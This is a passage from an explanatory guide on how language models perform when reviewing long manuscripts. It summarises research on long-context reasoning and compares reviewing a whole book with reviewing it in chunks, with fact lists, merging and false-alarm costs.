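| BCA | B: 11 | C: 5 | A: 12 |
| CAB | C: 10 | A: 9 | B: 8 |
| Total | 35 | 20 | 29 |

Every block had its lowest count when it stood in the middle, which points to a position effect. In the original order, the model found fewer than half as many problems in block B as in block A, but it found 11 in block B when that block came first. If block B had had low counts in every position, the text itself would have been the more likely cause. Block A probably does have more problems than the others, since it had the most comments overall, 35 against 25 for B and 24 for C.

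Results can also differ by chance. In the tests on scientific papers, o3 found many errors in one run that it missed in another, so each order needs at least two runs. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, reading the novel six times costs a little under $6, plus the replies.

To check for dilution, the author can give the model block B alone, as in the earlier chapter 7 test. If the model finds 16 problems this way but found only 11 when the block was at the start of the whole book, reordering can't recover the other five, because every order contains the same 120,000 tokens.

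## Why finding the right passages is not enough

A model can find both the sale of the car in chapter 4 and the drive in chapter 22 and still not report that they conflict. One reason is that many models reason less well when the input is long, even about passages they can quote word for word. Another is that some of the work in a review grows faster than the manuscript, because a longer text has more changes to track and many more pairs of passages to compare.

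### Exact quotations, wrong answers

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a model that can find everything it needs does as well on a long input as on a short one. They took short problems and split each into evidence and a question. The evidence went at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. There were four kinds of problem:

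- VarSum lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K consists of school maths problems, here with worked steps included in the evidence.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with four options.
- HumanEval asks for short computer programs.

In a separate request, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with Paul Graham's essays as filler.

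| Problems | Solved, no filler → 30,000 tokens | Copied exactly, no filler → 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96.0% → 11.0% | 100% → 83.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.8% → 75.5% | 99.1% → 89.0% |
| MMLU | 63.2% → 39.0% | 97.0% → 97.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% → 9.7% | 100% → 89.2% |

The clearest case is MMLU, where Llama's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when the essays were added, even though it copied the text just as reliably. On GSM8K, Llama's copying got worse by nearly as much as its solving, so poor retrieval might explain most of that loss. The other small model, Mistral 7B, fell from 68% to 2% accuracy on VarSum, although it still copied 99% of those problems exactly.

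In one example, the evidence was that *x*₁ = 100 and *x*₂ = *x*₁, and the model had to find *x*₂ + 46. The model repeated all this correctly and worked out that *x*₂ was 100, but three lines later it replied that it couldn't answer without the value of *x*₂.

These results show that a model can pass a strict retrieval test on a text and then fail at a simple task that depends on the same text. They don't prove that the model used the evidence while solving the problem, because copying and solving were separate requests.

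### Blank space and masked filler

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In another version, they put the blanks first and the evidence directly before the question. Finally, they masked the filler, which excluded it from the attention calculation. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

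| Problems | Essays in between | Blanks in between | Blanks before the evidence | Masked filler in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Attention dilution can't explain the losses that remain when the filler is masked. Suppose a problem has 200 tokens and the relevant one has an advantage of 8. By the earlier formula, that token gets about 94% of the weight. Adding 30,000 ordinary tokens would cut its weight to 9%, but adding 30,000 masked ones would leave it at 94%, because masked tokens are excluded from the softmax.

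Masking doesn't remove the distance between the evidence and the question. The masked tokens still occupy positions, so the question comes 30,000 positions after the evidence, and the position encoding reflects that gap. Training includes fewer examples of such long gaps. A training text of 8,000 tokens contains 7,900 pairs of tokens that are 100 positions apart, but only 100 pairs that are 7,900 apart. Texts of 7,900 tokens or fewer contain no pairs that far apart. Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier work, including a 2024 paper by An and colleagues, that attributes such problems to an uneven spread of positions in training.

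Placing the blanks first puts the evidence next to the question, which rules out distance as the cause but not dilution, because the model still attends to the blanks. Du and colleagues conclude that length by itself hurts performance, whatever the distance. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because none removes both distance and dilution. The distinction hardly matters for an author, since a long manuscript involves both. In the example novel, the sale of the car and the later drive are about 72,000 tokens apart, more than twice the longest gap in these tests.

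### Models that lost little

Larger commercial models handled blank space better. GPT-4o got every VarSum problem right at every length. With 30,000 blank tokens, it lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval and 1 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 also solved every VarSum problem, and its GSM8K score rose from 83.2% with no blank tokens to 91.8% with 15,000 and 89.4% with 30,000.

Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to follow the instruction to reply with just an option number. That would be a different problem from forgetting the facts or reasoning badly.

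The loss varies widely with the model and the task. The commercial models' results are harder to interpret because Du and colleagues didn't measure exact copying or use masking with those models. They ran each experiment only once, and all the models they tested are now old.

### Less checking after a long text

Newer models can also lose accuracy when the input is long, partly because they reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five models 400 olympiad maths problems, first alone and then after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays. Each full problem came at the end of the input, so the models didn't have to search for anything.

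| Model | Correct, alone → after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone → after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 |

On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini's score stayed at 89.6% even though it reasoned less, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In a closer study of Gemma and gpt-oss-120b on 30 maths problems, most of the loss was on the medium and hard problems.

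The models mainly did less checking. Rodionov and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first answer about 12% sooner after a long text, but its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. They then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler. With the filler, it also used "wait" less than half as often. The reasoning up to that point was the same in both conditions, so the filler must have made the model stop sooner.

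This matters for reviewing because a contradiction is easy to dismiss at first glance. The heroine might have bought another car, and a model has to go back and check before ruling that out.

Longer prompts can also lead models to copy more of the prompt into their reasoning. All seven models in *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) did so as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that came straight from the prompt rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Some copying helps a model compare passages, but a model that mostly copies the manuscript has fewer tokens left for judging it.

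Reasoning can also make retrieval worse. *RecaLLM* (2026) compared a direct request for an item with a maths problem whose answer told the model which item to look up. All the models retrieved far less accurately after the maths, even though they usually solved it correctly. Reviewing a manuscript is more like the maths version, because a model reading chapter 22 has to realise that it needs a fact from chapter 4.

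### Training on longer texts has a cost

Developers could train on longer texts if long gaps are rare in training, but Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found that this can make a model worse at other things. They trained each model on the same amount of text, 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, cut into pieces of between 512 and 32,768 tokens. The models were small, with 20 million to 750 million parameters.

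Models scored highest on language understanding and general knowledge with pieces of about 2,000 tokens, and predicted ordinary text best with pieces of about 8,000. Performance declined beyond those lengths at every model size.

The proposed explanation is that a model needs to store less knowledge in its parameters when it can look up the same information in the text it is given. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to answer questions with relevant documents supplied. These models did better when the documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. A model trained this way might also be less likely to notice that a manuscript gives the wrong date for a battle, though the experiments didn't involve reviewing.

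The small models were tested on short inputs, so the results show that training on long texts can hurt performance, but they don't explain why models fail on long manuscripts. They do suggest that training on ever longer texts won't improve every ability. The effect may differ in models the size of GPT-6 Astra.

### Correct sums, forgotten instructions

A pilot experiment from October 2026 gives reason not to look for a single length at which a model stops working. In *ATTENTION TAX, HANDOFF TAX*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave the small model gpt-oss-20b the same 100 arithmetic problems at five input lengths, twice at each length. The filler was prose without digits. The input began with an instruction to put the result on a final line in a set format.

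| Input, in tokens | Wrong result | Required line missing | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

Anchan and Sen fitted a line with one bend to the last column and estimated that the steep decline starts near 27,000 tokens. They call this estimate loosely determined. They tested no lengths between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the failure rate was the same at those two lengths. The rise in the failure rate between 32,000 and 63,000 tokens is much more certain.

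Nearly all of that rise came from the model not following the required format. Its arithmetic stayed about as good, and it still got the number right in 47 of the 51 longest cases with no final line. The 27,000-token figure therefore mostly reflects how long this model continues to follow an instruction, and it shouldn't serve as a general limit for manuscripts.

Writers can see the same fault when a model corrects grammar well but starts changing the dialect it was told to leave alone. This report earlier described that as a sign that the software had replaced the conversation with a summary, but the pilot shows that it can also happen while the instruction is still in the context window.

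### Keeping track of changes

Anchan and Sen also gave gpt-oss-20b a task in which nearly every step depended on earlier ones. The model had to track an account's balance as transactions arrived, each about 400 tokens long. Some transactions reversed an earlier payment that was listed only by its number, so the model had to find the amount earlier in the text.

The model got 2.7% of the steps wrong when the input was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when the input was over 36,000. The final balance was right for 49% of accounts with 20 transactions, 4% of those with 50 and none of those with 100. Part of the rise in failed steps came from percentage fees, which were wrong whenever the balance before them was wrong. Without the fees, the failure rate still rose from 2.1% to 68%.

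Errors build up here as they do in repeated edits. A model that handles each change correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. Novels also contain chains of changes. For example, a letter may pass between six people before the inspector reads it, and a reviewer who misses one exchange will be wrong about who could have known its contents.

Finding a fact and tracking one are different skills. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on both, with 30 trials at each length. The model retrieved a fact every time from inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, but its success rate at following a variable through six steps had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

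Tasks with longer inputs usually also require longer chains of reasoning, so it is hard to tell which makes models less accurate. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separated the two by asking logic questions of different difficulty about the same text. Longer inputs and longer chains of reasoning each lowered accuracy, to a similar degree. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that programming agents also did worse when they had to make more repairs that depended on one another, even when their inputs were of similar length. A shorter manuscript with a complicated plot may therefore be harder to review than a longer one with a simple plot.

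### LEAPS and the leading models

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, tested 30 models. It has six tests of tracking changes and six of learning patterns. In one of the tracking tests, each of 100 tables has five cups, with balls under three of them. The input lists a series of swaps, each between two cups, and the model has to give the final positions of the balls on one table. In one of the pattern tests, the input shows how someone ranked earlier papers, and the model has to rank new ones by the same preferences.

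At 512,000 tokens, five leading models had nearly perfect scores on retrieval tests. But on the cups test and two other tracking tests, they often did no better than simple guessing, such as naming cups at random.

Yen and colleagues put all the tests on a common scale by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores varied. A score of 0 is the average across the 30 models and all the lengths, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better. On the cups test, one standard deviation is about 23 percentage points.

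| Model | Tracking changes, 8,000 → 128,000 tokens | Learning patterns, 8,000 → 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 → 1.28 | 1.59 → 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 → 0.52 | 1.51 → 1.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 → 1.09 | 0.68 → 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 → 1.00 | 1.05 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 31B, chat version | 0.31 → −0.46 | 0.42 → 0.40 |
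| Simple guess | −0.16 → −0.40 | 0.13 → −0.04 |

Every model in the table got worse at tracking. Gemma's retrieval score fell only from 100% to 99.1% over the same range. Scores for learning patterns fell less than those for tracking, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose. But a longer input contains more examples to learn from, so an ideal learner would improve too. An editor learns a pattern when she notices by chapter 3 that the author never puts a comma after a short opening phrase, and stops adding one.

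LEAPS is harder than a novel in some ways. Few books require a reader to keep track of as much as a hundred tables of moving cups. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to write programs, although doing so would have made several of the tests easy. They didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

More reasoning helped only up to a point. Yen and colleagues compared several open models with the base models they were built from. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.97 on tracking, against 0.46 for its base model. At 128,000 tokens it did worse than the base model, scoring −0.93 against −0.20. Reasoning models often ran out of tokens while writing out every swap. Others used a rule that was too simple. For example, gpt-oss-120b inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the data. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000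 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 added little further improvement.

This comparison covered only open models with limited room to reason. The highest scores in LEAPS came from commercial models, most of which reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show that authors should turn reasoning off.

### Finding one fault or finding them all

Because a general request for a review gives no words to search for, the model has to check many candidates. Jain and Velingker (2026) studied a simple task of this kind in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. They gave models a list of about 26,000 made-up words (128,000 tokens) and asked for the one place where five words in a row were in alphabetical order.

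The table shows the share of correct answers at high reasoning effort with at most 16,000 output tokens. The near misses were eight runs of five words with one pair out of order.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find a run of five, near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
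| Find a run of five, near misses close to it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

In the second task, the longest run still had five words. But after finding it, a model also had to check that no other run was longer. A writer makes the same change to the task by asking for "the weakest scene" instead of "a weak scene", or for all the contradictions instead of one.

The near misses did little harm when they were grouped near the right answer, perhaps because they made that part of the list stand out. In a novel, though, apparent contradictions that turn out to be fine are scattered throughout the book.

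Running out of output tokens was the main cause of failure. When allowed 128,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4 found the run of five 92% of the time. Jain and Velingker then used shorter words, so that 60,000 fitted into an input of the same length, 128,000 tokens, and its success fell to 10%. The new list had more places to check. Four random words are in alphabetical order once in 24 times, so the original list had roughly 1,100 places where four words in a row were in order, and the new list had about 2,500.

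A manuscript's token count is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to review. A family saga with sixty named characters gives a model more to check than a novel of the same length with two characters.

### How well models follow novels

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on novels, asking them to report the plot, the state of the story's world and how much time had passed. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, or about 48,000 words, which would be the end of chapter 16 in the example novel.

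This study is closer to an author's situation than the tests with lists of words or cups, because all three questions depend on many passages at once. A reviewer also needs to know the answers. A model that doesn't know how much time has passed, for instance, can't notice that a pregnancy lasts fourteen months. But summarising a book is a different task from finding faults in it, and the study appeared in March 2026, before the current models.

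### 435 pairs of chapters

The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the text, as the earlier count of 500-word passages showed. A manuscript with *n* chapters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of chapters, so 10 chapters make 45 pairs and the example novel's 30 chapters make 435, almost ten times as many.

Some contradictions appear only when the reader combines three chapters. One chapter might say that the funeral is on Monday, another that the inspector arrives two days after it, and a third that he arrives on a Tuesday. There are 120 ways to choose three chapters from ten, and 4,060 ways to choose three from 30.

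A model's output doesn't grow in the same way. If the model used its whole limit of 128,000 output tokens to compare chapters, it would have about 2,800 tokens for each pair in the shorter manuscript and fewer than 300 for each in the novel. Most pairs need no written comparison, and attention can link related passages while the model reads. But if the model has to reason about suspicious pairs before judging them, it has to choose which ones to reason about.

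### Ten comments for any manuscript

A review can also miss more of the problems in a long manuscript because the reply stays the same length, even if the model recognises faults equally well in long and short texts. Suppose a model always makes ten comments, each identifying a different problem, and every manuscript has one problem per page. The review would catch all ten problems in a 10-page story but only ten of the 300 in a 300-page book, so recall would be 100% for the story and 3.3% for the book.

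No published study seems to have measured whether a model makes more comments on longer texts. *PRAIB* (2026) counted the points in 804 human reviews of conference papers and found an average of 5.58 weaknesses per review, with half of the reviews listing between 3 and 7. It didn't compare those counts with the papers' lengths. Gao and colleagues studied length, but only its effect on scores.

The best indirect evidence comes from another experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, which gave the five models two maths problems in one request. The models used only 18% to 44% more reasoning than for a single problem, and their accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. If models similarly reason less about each chapter when reviewing a whole book, the review will be shallower even if it has more comments. On the science questions, though, Gemini 3 Flash solved pairs of problems almost as well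 as single ones.

An author can check whether reply length limited the review by asking, "What else did you find?" If the next ten comments are as good as the first ten, the model stopped too early. If they are mostly trivial or wrong, it has probably run out of problems it can find in the text as given.

### Finding out why a contradiction was missed

When a review misses a known contradiction, three short requests can help to find the reason. Each should go in a new conversation:

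1. Give the model the whole book and ask it to quote every passage about the heroine's car.
2. Give it the whole book and ask whether the passages about the car in chapters 4 and 22 contradict each other.
3. Give it only those two passages and ask the same question.

| Quotes both passages | Sees the conflict in the whole book | Sees the conflict in the two passages alone | Likely reason for the miss |
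|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The model didn't find the passages |
| Yes | No | Yes | The long input weakened its reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It never compared the passages, or left the problem out of its reply |
| Yes | No | No | It doesn't recognise the conflict at any length |

Testing one contradiction isn't enough for a firm diagnosis, because a model may answer differently the next time. Testing five or six, twice each, gives a much better idea. The third row also needs careful interpretation, because the second request tells the model exactly where to look, unlike an ordinary review request.

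## Reviewing the manuscript whole or in parts

An author can give a model the whole book at once or in chunks. Given the whole book, the model can compare chapter 4 with chapter 22, but it is exposed to all the effects of length. Chunking keeps each request short, but the model can't see the rest of the book. Which method finds more problems depends largely on how many involve more than one passage.

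### The break-even point

Suppose that chunking finds a share *c* of the local problems and none of the cross-passage ones. A single pass finds a share *s* of the local problems and a share *g* of the cross-passage ones. If *x* is the share of all problems that are cross-passage, the recall of each method is:

- chunking: (1 − *x*)*c*
- single pass: (1 − *x*)*s* + *xg*

Chunking therefore finds more when (1 − *x*)(*c* − *s*) > *xg*, which is the same as *x* < (*c* − *s*) / (*c* − *s* + *g*).

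This example uses invented values of *c* = 0.50, *s* = 0.35 and *g* = 0.20, although the 15-point gap between *c* and *s* is close to the 13.5 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained on SPOT when it was given only the page with the error. With these values, chunking finds more problems as long as *x* is below 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%. The table shows how many problems each method would find in a manuscript with 100 of them.

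| Cross-passage problems | Chunking finds | Single pass finds | Both together find at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 32 | 44 |
| 43 | 29 | 29 | 37 |
| 60 | 20 | 26 | 32 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the single pass finds no local problems that the review in chunks missed. It would probably find some, so an author who can use both methods should do so.

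The formula weights every problem equally, but a character driving a car she has already sold may matter more than a missing comma. If each cross-passage problem counts as much as three local ones, the condition becomes (1 − *x*)(*c* − *s*) > 3*xg*, and chunking is better only when *x* is below 20%. The author's request also affects *x*, which is close to 0 for a spelling and grammar check and close to 1 for a timeline check.

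Chunking may find a share *k* of the cross-passage problems if each chunk comes with a list of facts from the rest of the book. The condition then becomes (1 − *x*)(*c* − *s*) > *x*(*g* − *k*). With *k* = 0.10, the break-even point rises from 43% to 60%.

### When splitting wins

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, analyse the same choice for tasks in general. In their account, a system that splits a text keeps a share of the ideal score equal to the product of three factors:

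- The task factor is what would survive if every chunk produced perfect notes and a perfect merger combined them. It is low when the answer depends on links between chunks.
- The merging factor is what the actual merger preserves when it receives perfect notes.
- The model factor is what remains after the model's mistakes within the chunks.

With factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, the system keeps 68% of the ideal score. A single pass loses nothing to splitting or merging, but its loss grows with the length of the text. Xu and colleagues prove that if this loss grows faster than in proportion to length, and the loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit, splitting must score higher beyond some length. Their results on one task fit the first assumption. When asked for a number by its rank in a list, such as the second-smallest, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time with 1,000 tokens, 54% with 64,000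 and 33% with 128,000.

They then compared single passes with chunking on texts of 128,000 tokens, slightly longer than the example novel. The table gives scores out of 100, with the best chunk size for each task.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole → chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, whole → chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 60 → 100 | 15 → 100 |
| Find the second-smallest number, or similar | 11 → 55 | 9 → 57 |
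| Answer open questions | 23 → 42 | 56 → 63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 31 → 48 | 23 → 46 |
| Summarise a book | 13 → 15 | 19 → 28 |
| Identify an unnamed character in a script | 19 → 18 | 18 → 17 |

Chunking helped with every task except the last, identifying the unnamed character. With chunks, GPT-4o-mini did better at finding numbers than the stronger GPT-4o did in a single pass (55% against 33%). But to identify the character, a model has to work out who speaks to whom across the whole script, which it can't do from any single chunk. Judging whether a heroine's change of heart is convincing is a similar task.

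These figures make chunking look slightly better than it is, because Xu and colleagues chose the best chunk size after seeing the results. The models are also old, and none of the tasks is a review.

Anchan and Sen studied a chain of agents, each of which continues the previous one's work from a short note. In their model, a single agent is subject to an "attention tax" that grows with everything it has already read, while a chain is subject to a "handoff tax" for whatever each note leaves out. The chain does better when the attention tax it avoids exceeds the handoff tax. They measured both taxes for gpt-oss-20b on the account-balance task and predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at about 10 transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction.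 They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover point is unconfirmed.

### Where to cut, and how large to make the chunks

The simplest way to split a text is to cut it after a fixed number of tokens, but this may separate a question from its answer. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of searching chemistry texts, also describes cutting where the topic shifts and cutting at section headings, with very short sections joined to their neighbours. It notes the usual expectation that small chunks help locate evidence more precisely, while large ones keep more of the surrounding text.

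The author's own divisions are a sensible place to start splitting a manuscript, because a scene or a section of a paper usually contains what a reader needs to judge its sentences. A long chapter can be split at scene breaks.

The best size depends on the task. These are Xu and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 70B on the 128,000-token texts:

| Chunk size, in tokens | Open questions | Summary | Unnamed character |
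|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 | 16 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 55 | 19 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 55 | 23 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 56 | 28 | 7 |
| 16,000 | 63 | 24 | 7 |
| 32,000 | 54 | 23 | 13 |
| 64,000 | 41 | 21 | 17 |
| Whole text | 56 | 19 | 18 |

For questions and summaries, the score rises and then falls as chunks get larger. Very small chunks lack context, and very large ones bring back the problems of long inputs. On the unnamed-character task, larger chunks always did at least as well as smaller ones. Across the three models tested, the best chunk sizes for questions and summaries were between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. A 3,000-word chapter, at about 4,000 tokens, is at the lower end of that range.

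Xu and colleagues found that a small trial can identify a good chunk size. When they chose the size by testing each one on five random documents, all three models got the best possible score on open questions. On summaries, the models scored 14, 24 and 29, where the best possible scores were 15, 28 and 29. Testing on three documents was less reliable. For Llama, it led to choosing 2,000-token chunks, which scored 55 on open questions, when 16,000-token chunks would have scored 63.

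Overlapping the chunks to protect passages near a cut didn't help much. When Xu and colleagues repeated 1,000 tokens between neighbouring 16,000-token chunks, Llama's score fell from 63 to 54 on open questions and rose from 24 to 25 on summaries. With 4,000-token chunks, both scores fell. Overlap can't help with the car, because the two passages are eighteen chapters apart. In a review, it may also produce two comments on the same fault.

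The novelist can also combine chunks so that every pair of chapters appears together in at least one request. Dividing the 30 chapters into six blocks of five gives 15 pairs of blocks. Giving the model each pair of blocks in a separate request, and asking only for contradictions, covers all 435 pairs of chapters. Each request has 40,000 tokens instead of 120,000, and all 15 cost about $4.80 to read at the Claude Fable 5.2 price, compared with $0.96 for a single pass. The model would still miss contradictions that depend on three chapters from three different blocks.

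### Sending a list of facts with each chunk

A model reviewing chapter 22 can catch the error about the car if its prompt includes the fact that the heroine sold it. The author can supply such facts by having a model keep a list of names, ages, dates, family relations, possessions and preferred spellings, and sending the list with every chunk.

The best test of this approach comes from Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in research papers from eight fields and compared a single pass with OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the University of Chicago. It works as follows:

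1. The program joins paragraphs into passages of up to about 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 words.
2. For each passage, the model receives a list of checks, the five passages before it, the two after it, and a running summary of the paper so far.
3. A separate request adds new definitions, assumptions and claims from the passage to the summary. The summary may grow to 4,000 tokens or a tenth of the paper's length, whichever is larger.
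4. A final request merges comments that describe the same problem.

The table shows the share of planted errors found in 24 papers. The last column shows how much the number of missed errors fell.

| Model | Single pass | Passage by passage, with summary | Fall in missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 36% |
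| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 21% |

All six models found more errors when they reviewed the manuscript passage by passage, but perhaps not for the reason the break-even formula suggests. GPT-5.5's recall rose only from 45.8% to 47.3% for small errors within equations, the most local kind. It rose from 67.0% to 83.3% for false claims and from 67.0% to 85.2% for faulty experiments, which often take some knowledge of the rest of the paper to detect. The summary may have helped the model find these errors.

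The number of comments may also have mattered. In another test from the same study, GPT-5.5 made about 7 comments per weaker paper in a single pass and 22 when it worked passage by passage. Writing a separate reply for each passage means that one short reply no longer limits the whole review. Nguyen and colleagues ran all the models without their reasoning modes, so the gain might be different for a model that reasons at length before answering.

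The additional context is expensive. In that other test, reviewing the papers with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $27 for single passes and $177 for OpenAIReview, or roughly $0.18 and $1.20 per review. With the same settings, the novel would have 60 passages, each sent with up to 14,000 tokens of neighbouring text and 12,000 of summary. The input would total up to 1.7 million tokens, or about $13 at the Claude Fable 5.2 price, not counting the output and the requests that update the summary. Sending each chapter once with a 2,000-token list of facts would cost about $1.44.

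A list can help only with what it contains, and whoever writes it has to record the sale in chapter 4 without knowing that it will matter in chapter 22. Asking for every change of ownership, place, date or relationship is therefore safer than asking for "the important events".

### Merging the results

Once the model has gone through every chunk, the author has 30 sets of notes or comments. There are two common ways to turn notes into an account of the whole book. In hierarchical merging, the model combines notes in groups, for example 30 sets into five, then five into one. In the other, the model keeps one summary and updates it after each chapter.

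Suppose a fact has a 2% chance of disappearing each time the model rewrites its notes. If the model keeps updating a single summary, a fact from chapter 1 goes through 29 rewrites by the end of the book and has about a 56% chance (0.98²⁹) of surviving. In the two-step hierarchy, it goes through only two rewrites and has a 96% chance. However, the hierarchy makes the model summarise chapter 22 without knowing about chapter 4, so it may leave out the drive as unimportant. An updated summary lets the model read each chapter in light of the earlier ones. Adding new facts to a list without rewriting the old ones avoids most of the loss but makes the list longer.

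The request for each chunk also has to suit the final question. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If the model returns only the second-smallest number from each chunk, the answer may be lost, so it has to return the two smallest. Likewise, an author who wants the three weakest scenes in a book should ask for the three weakest in each chunk, since they may all be in the same one. Xu and colleagues had a model write matching instructions for the chunks and the merger, which gave better results than repeating the original question for each chunk.

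Comments need less merging than notes, because most of them concern one place. OpenAIReview's final request reduced the average number of comments per paper from 13.3 to 9.3 with DeepSeek and from 12.6 to 10.1 with Qwen. Some of the removed comments may have been correct, so an author should keep the full list until the work is finished. Nguyen and colleagues used the unmerged comments for their main results, so the recall figures don't include any loss from merging.

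### Sixty false alarms

Every chunk gives the model another chance to object to something that is fine. If each of the 30 chapters is a chunk and the model raises two false alarms per chunk, it raises 60 in total.

In the earlier example, where 20 of the 100 problems were cross-passage, chunking found 40 real problems. With 60 false alarms, its precision is 40%. A single pass that found 32 real problems and raised 10 false alarms would have a precision of 76%. If each comment takes three minutes to check, the author spends five hours on the chunked review and about two on the single pass. The chunked review therefore finds eight more real problems but takes about three more hours to check.

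The expected rate of false alarms depends on who judges the comments. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a panel of models and checking programs to assess comments on papers with no planted errors. For most of the systems tested, the panel called fewer than 10% of the comments clearly false. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers.

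Authors rate the comments less favorably. In a trial by Teo and colleagues, authors agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated, or 68%. Users of the public version of OpenAIReview upvoted 407 comments and downvoted 283. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 39% of the downvoted comments were false alarms, 17% were trivial, and 15% asked for unreasonable detail. Only 2.5% of all comments received a vote, so these figures may not represent the rest.

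Chunking also causes false alarms in which the model reports that the text never explains something, though another chapter does. OpenAIReview tells the model to check whether the surrounding text resolves a concern before reporting it. An author can go further by giving the model the whole book with each doubtful comment and asking whether any passage answers it. Current models are good at answering definite questions like this.

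Another safeguard is to require evidence for each comment. The system described in *PaperDoctor* (2026) checks writing section by section, labels clear mistakes as errors and matters of style as suggestions, and must quote the original sentence for every issue. The author, or a simple program, can then search for each quotation and discard comments on sentences that aren't in the manuscript, though this won't remove wrong judgements about sentences that are.

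### Reviewers that combine both methods

Multi-Layered Review, the system by Teo and colleagues, reads the main text closely and the rest quickly. A small model summarises the appendix, partly so that the review doesn't raise issues the appendix already answers. A stronger model then works in three steps, receiving the full main text each time. It writes an outline, then takes detailed notes with supporting evidence and possible weaknesses, and finally writes the review from those notes and the appendix summary.

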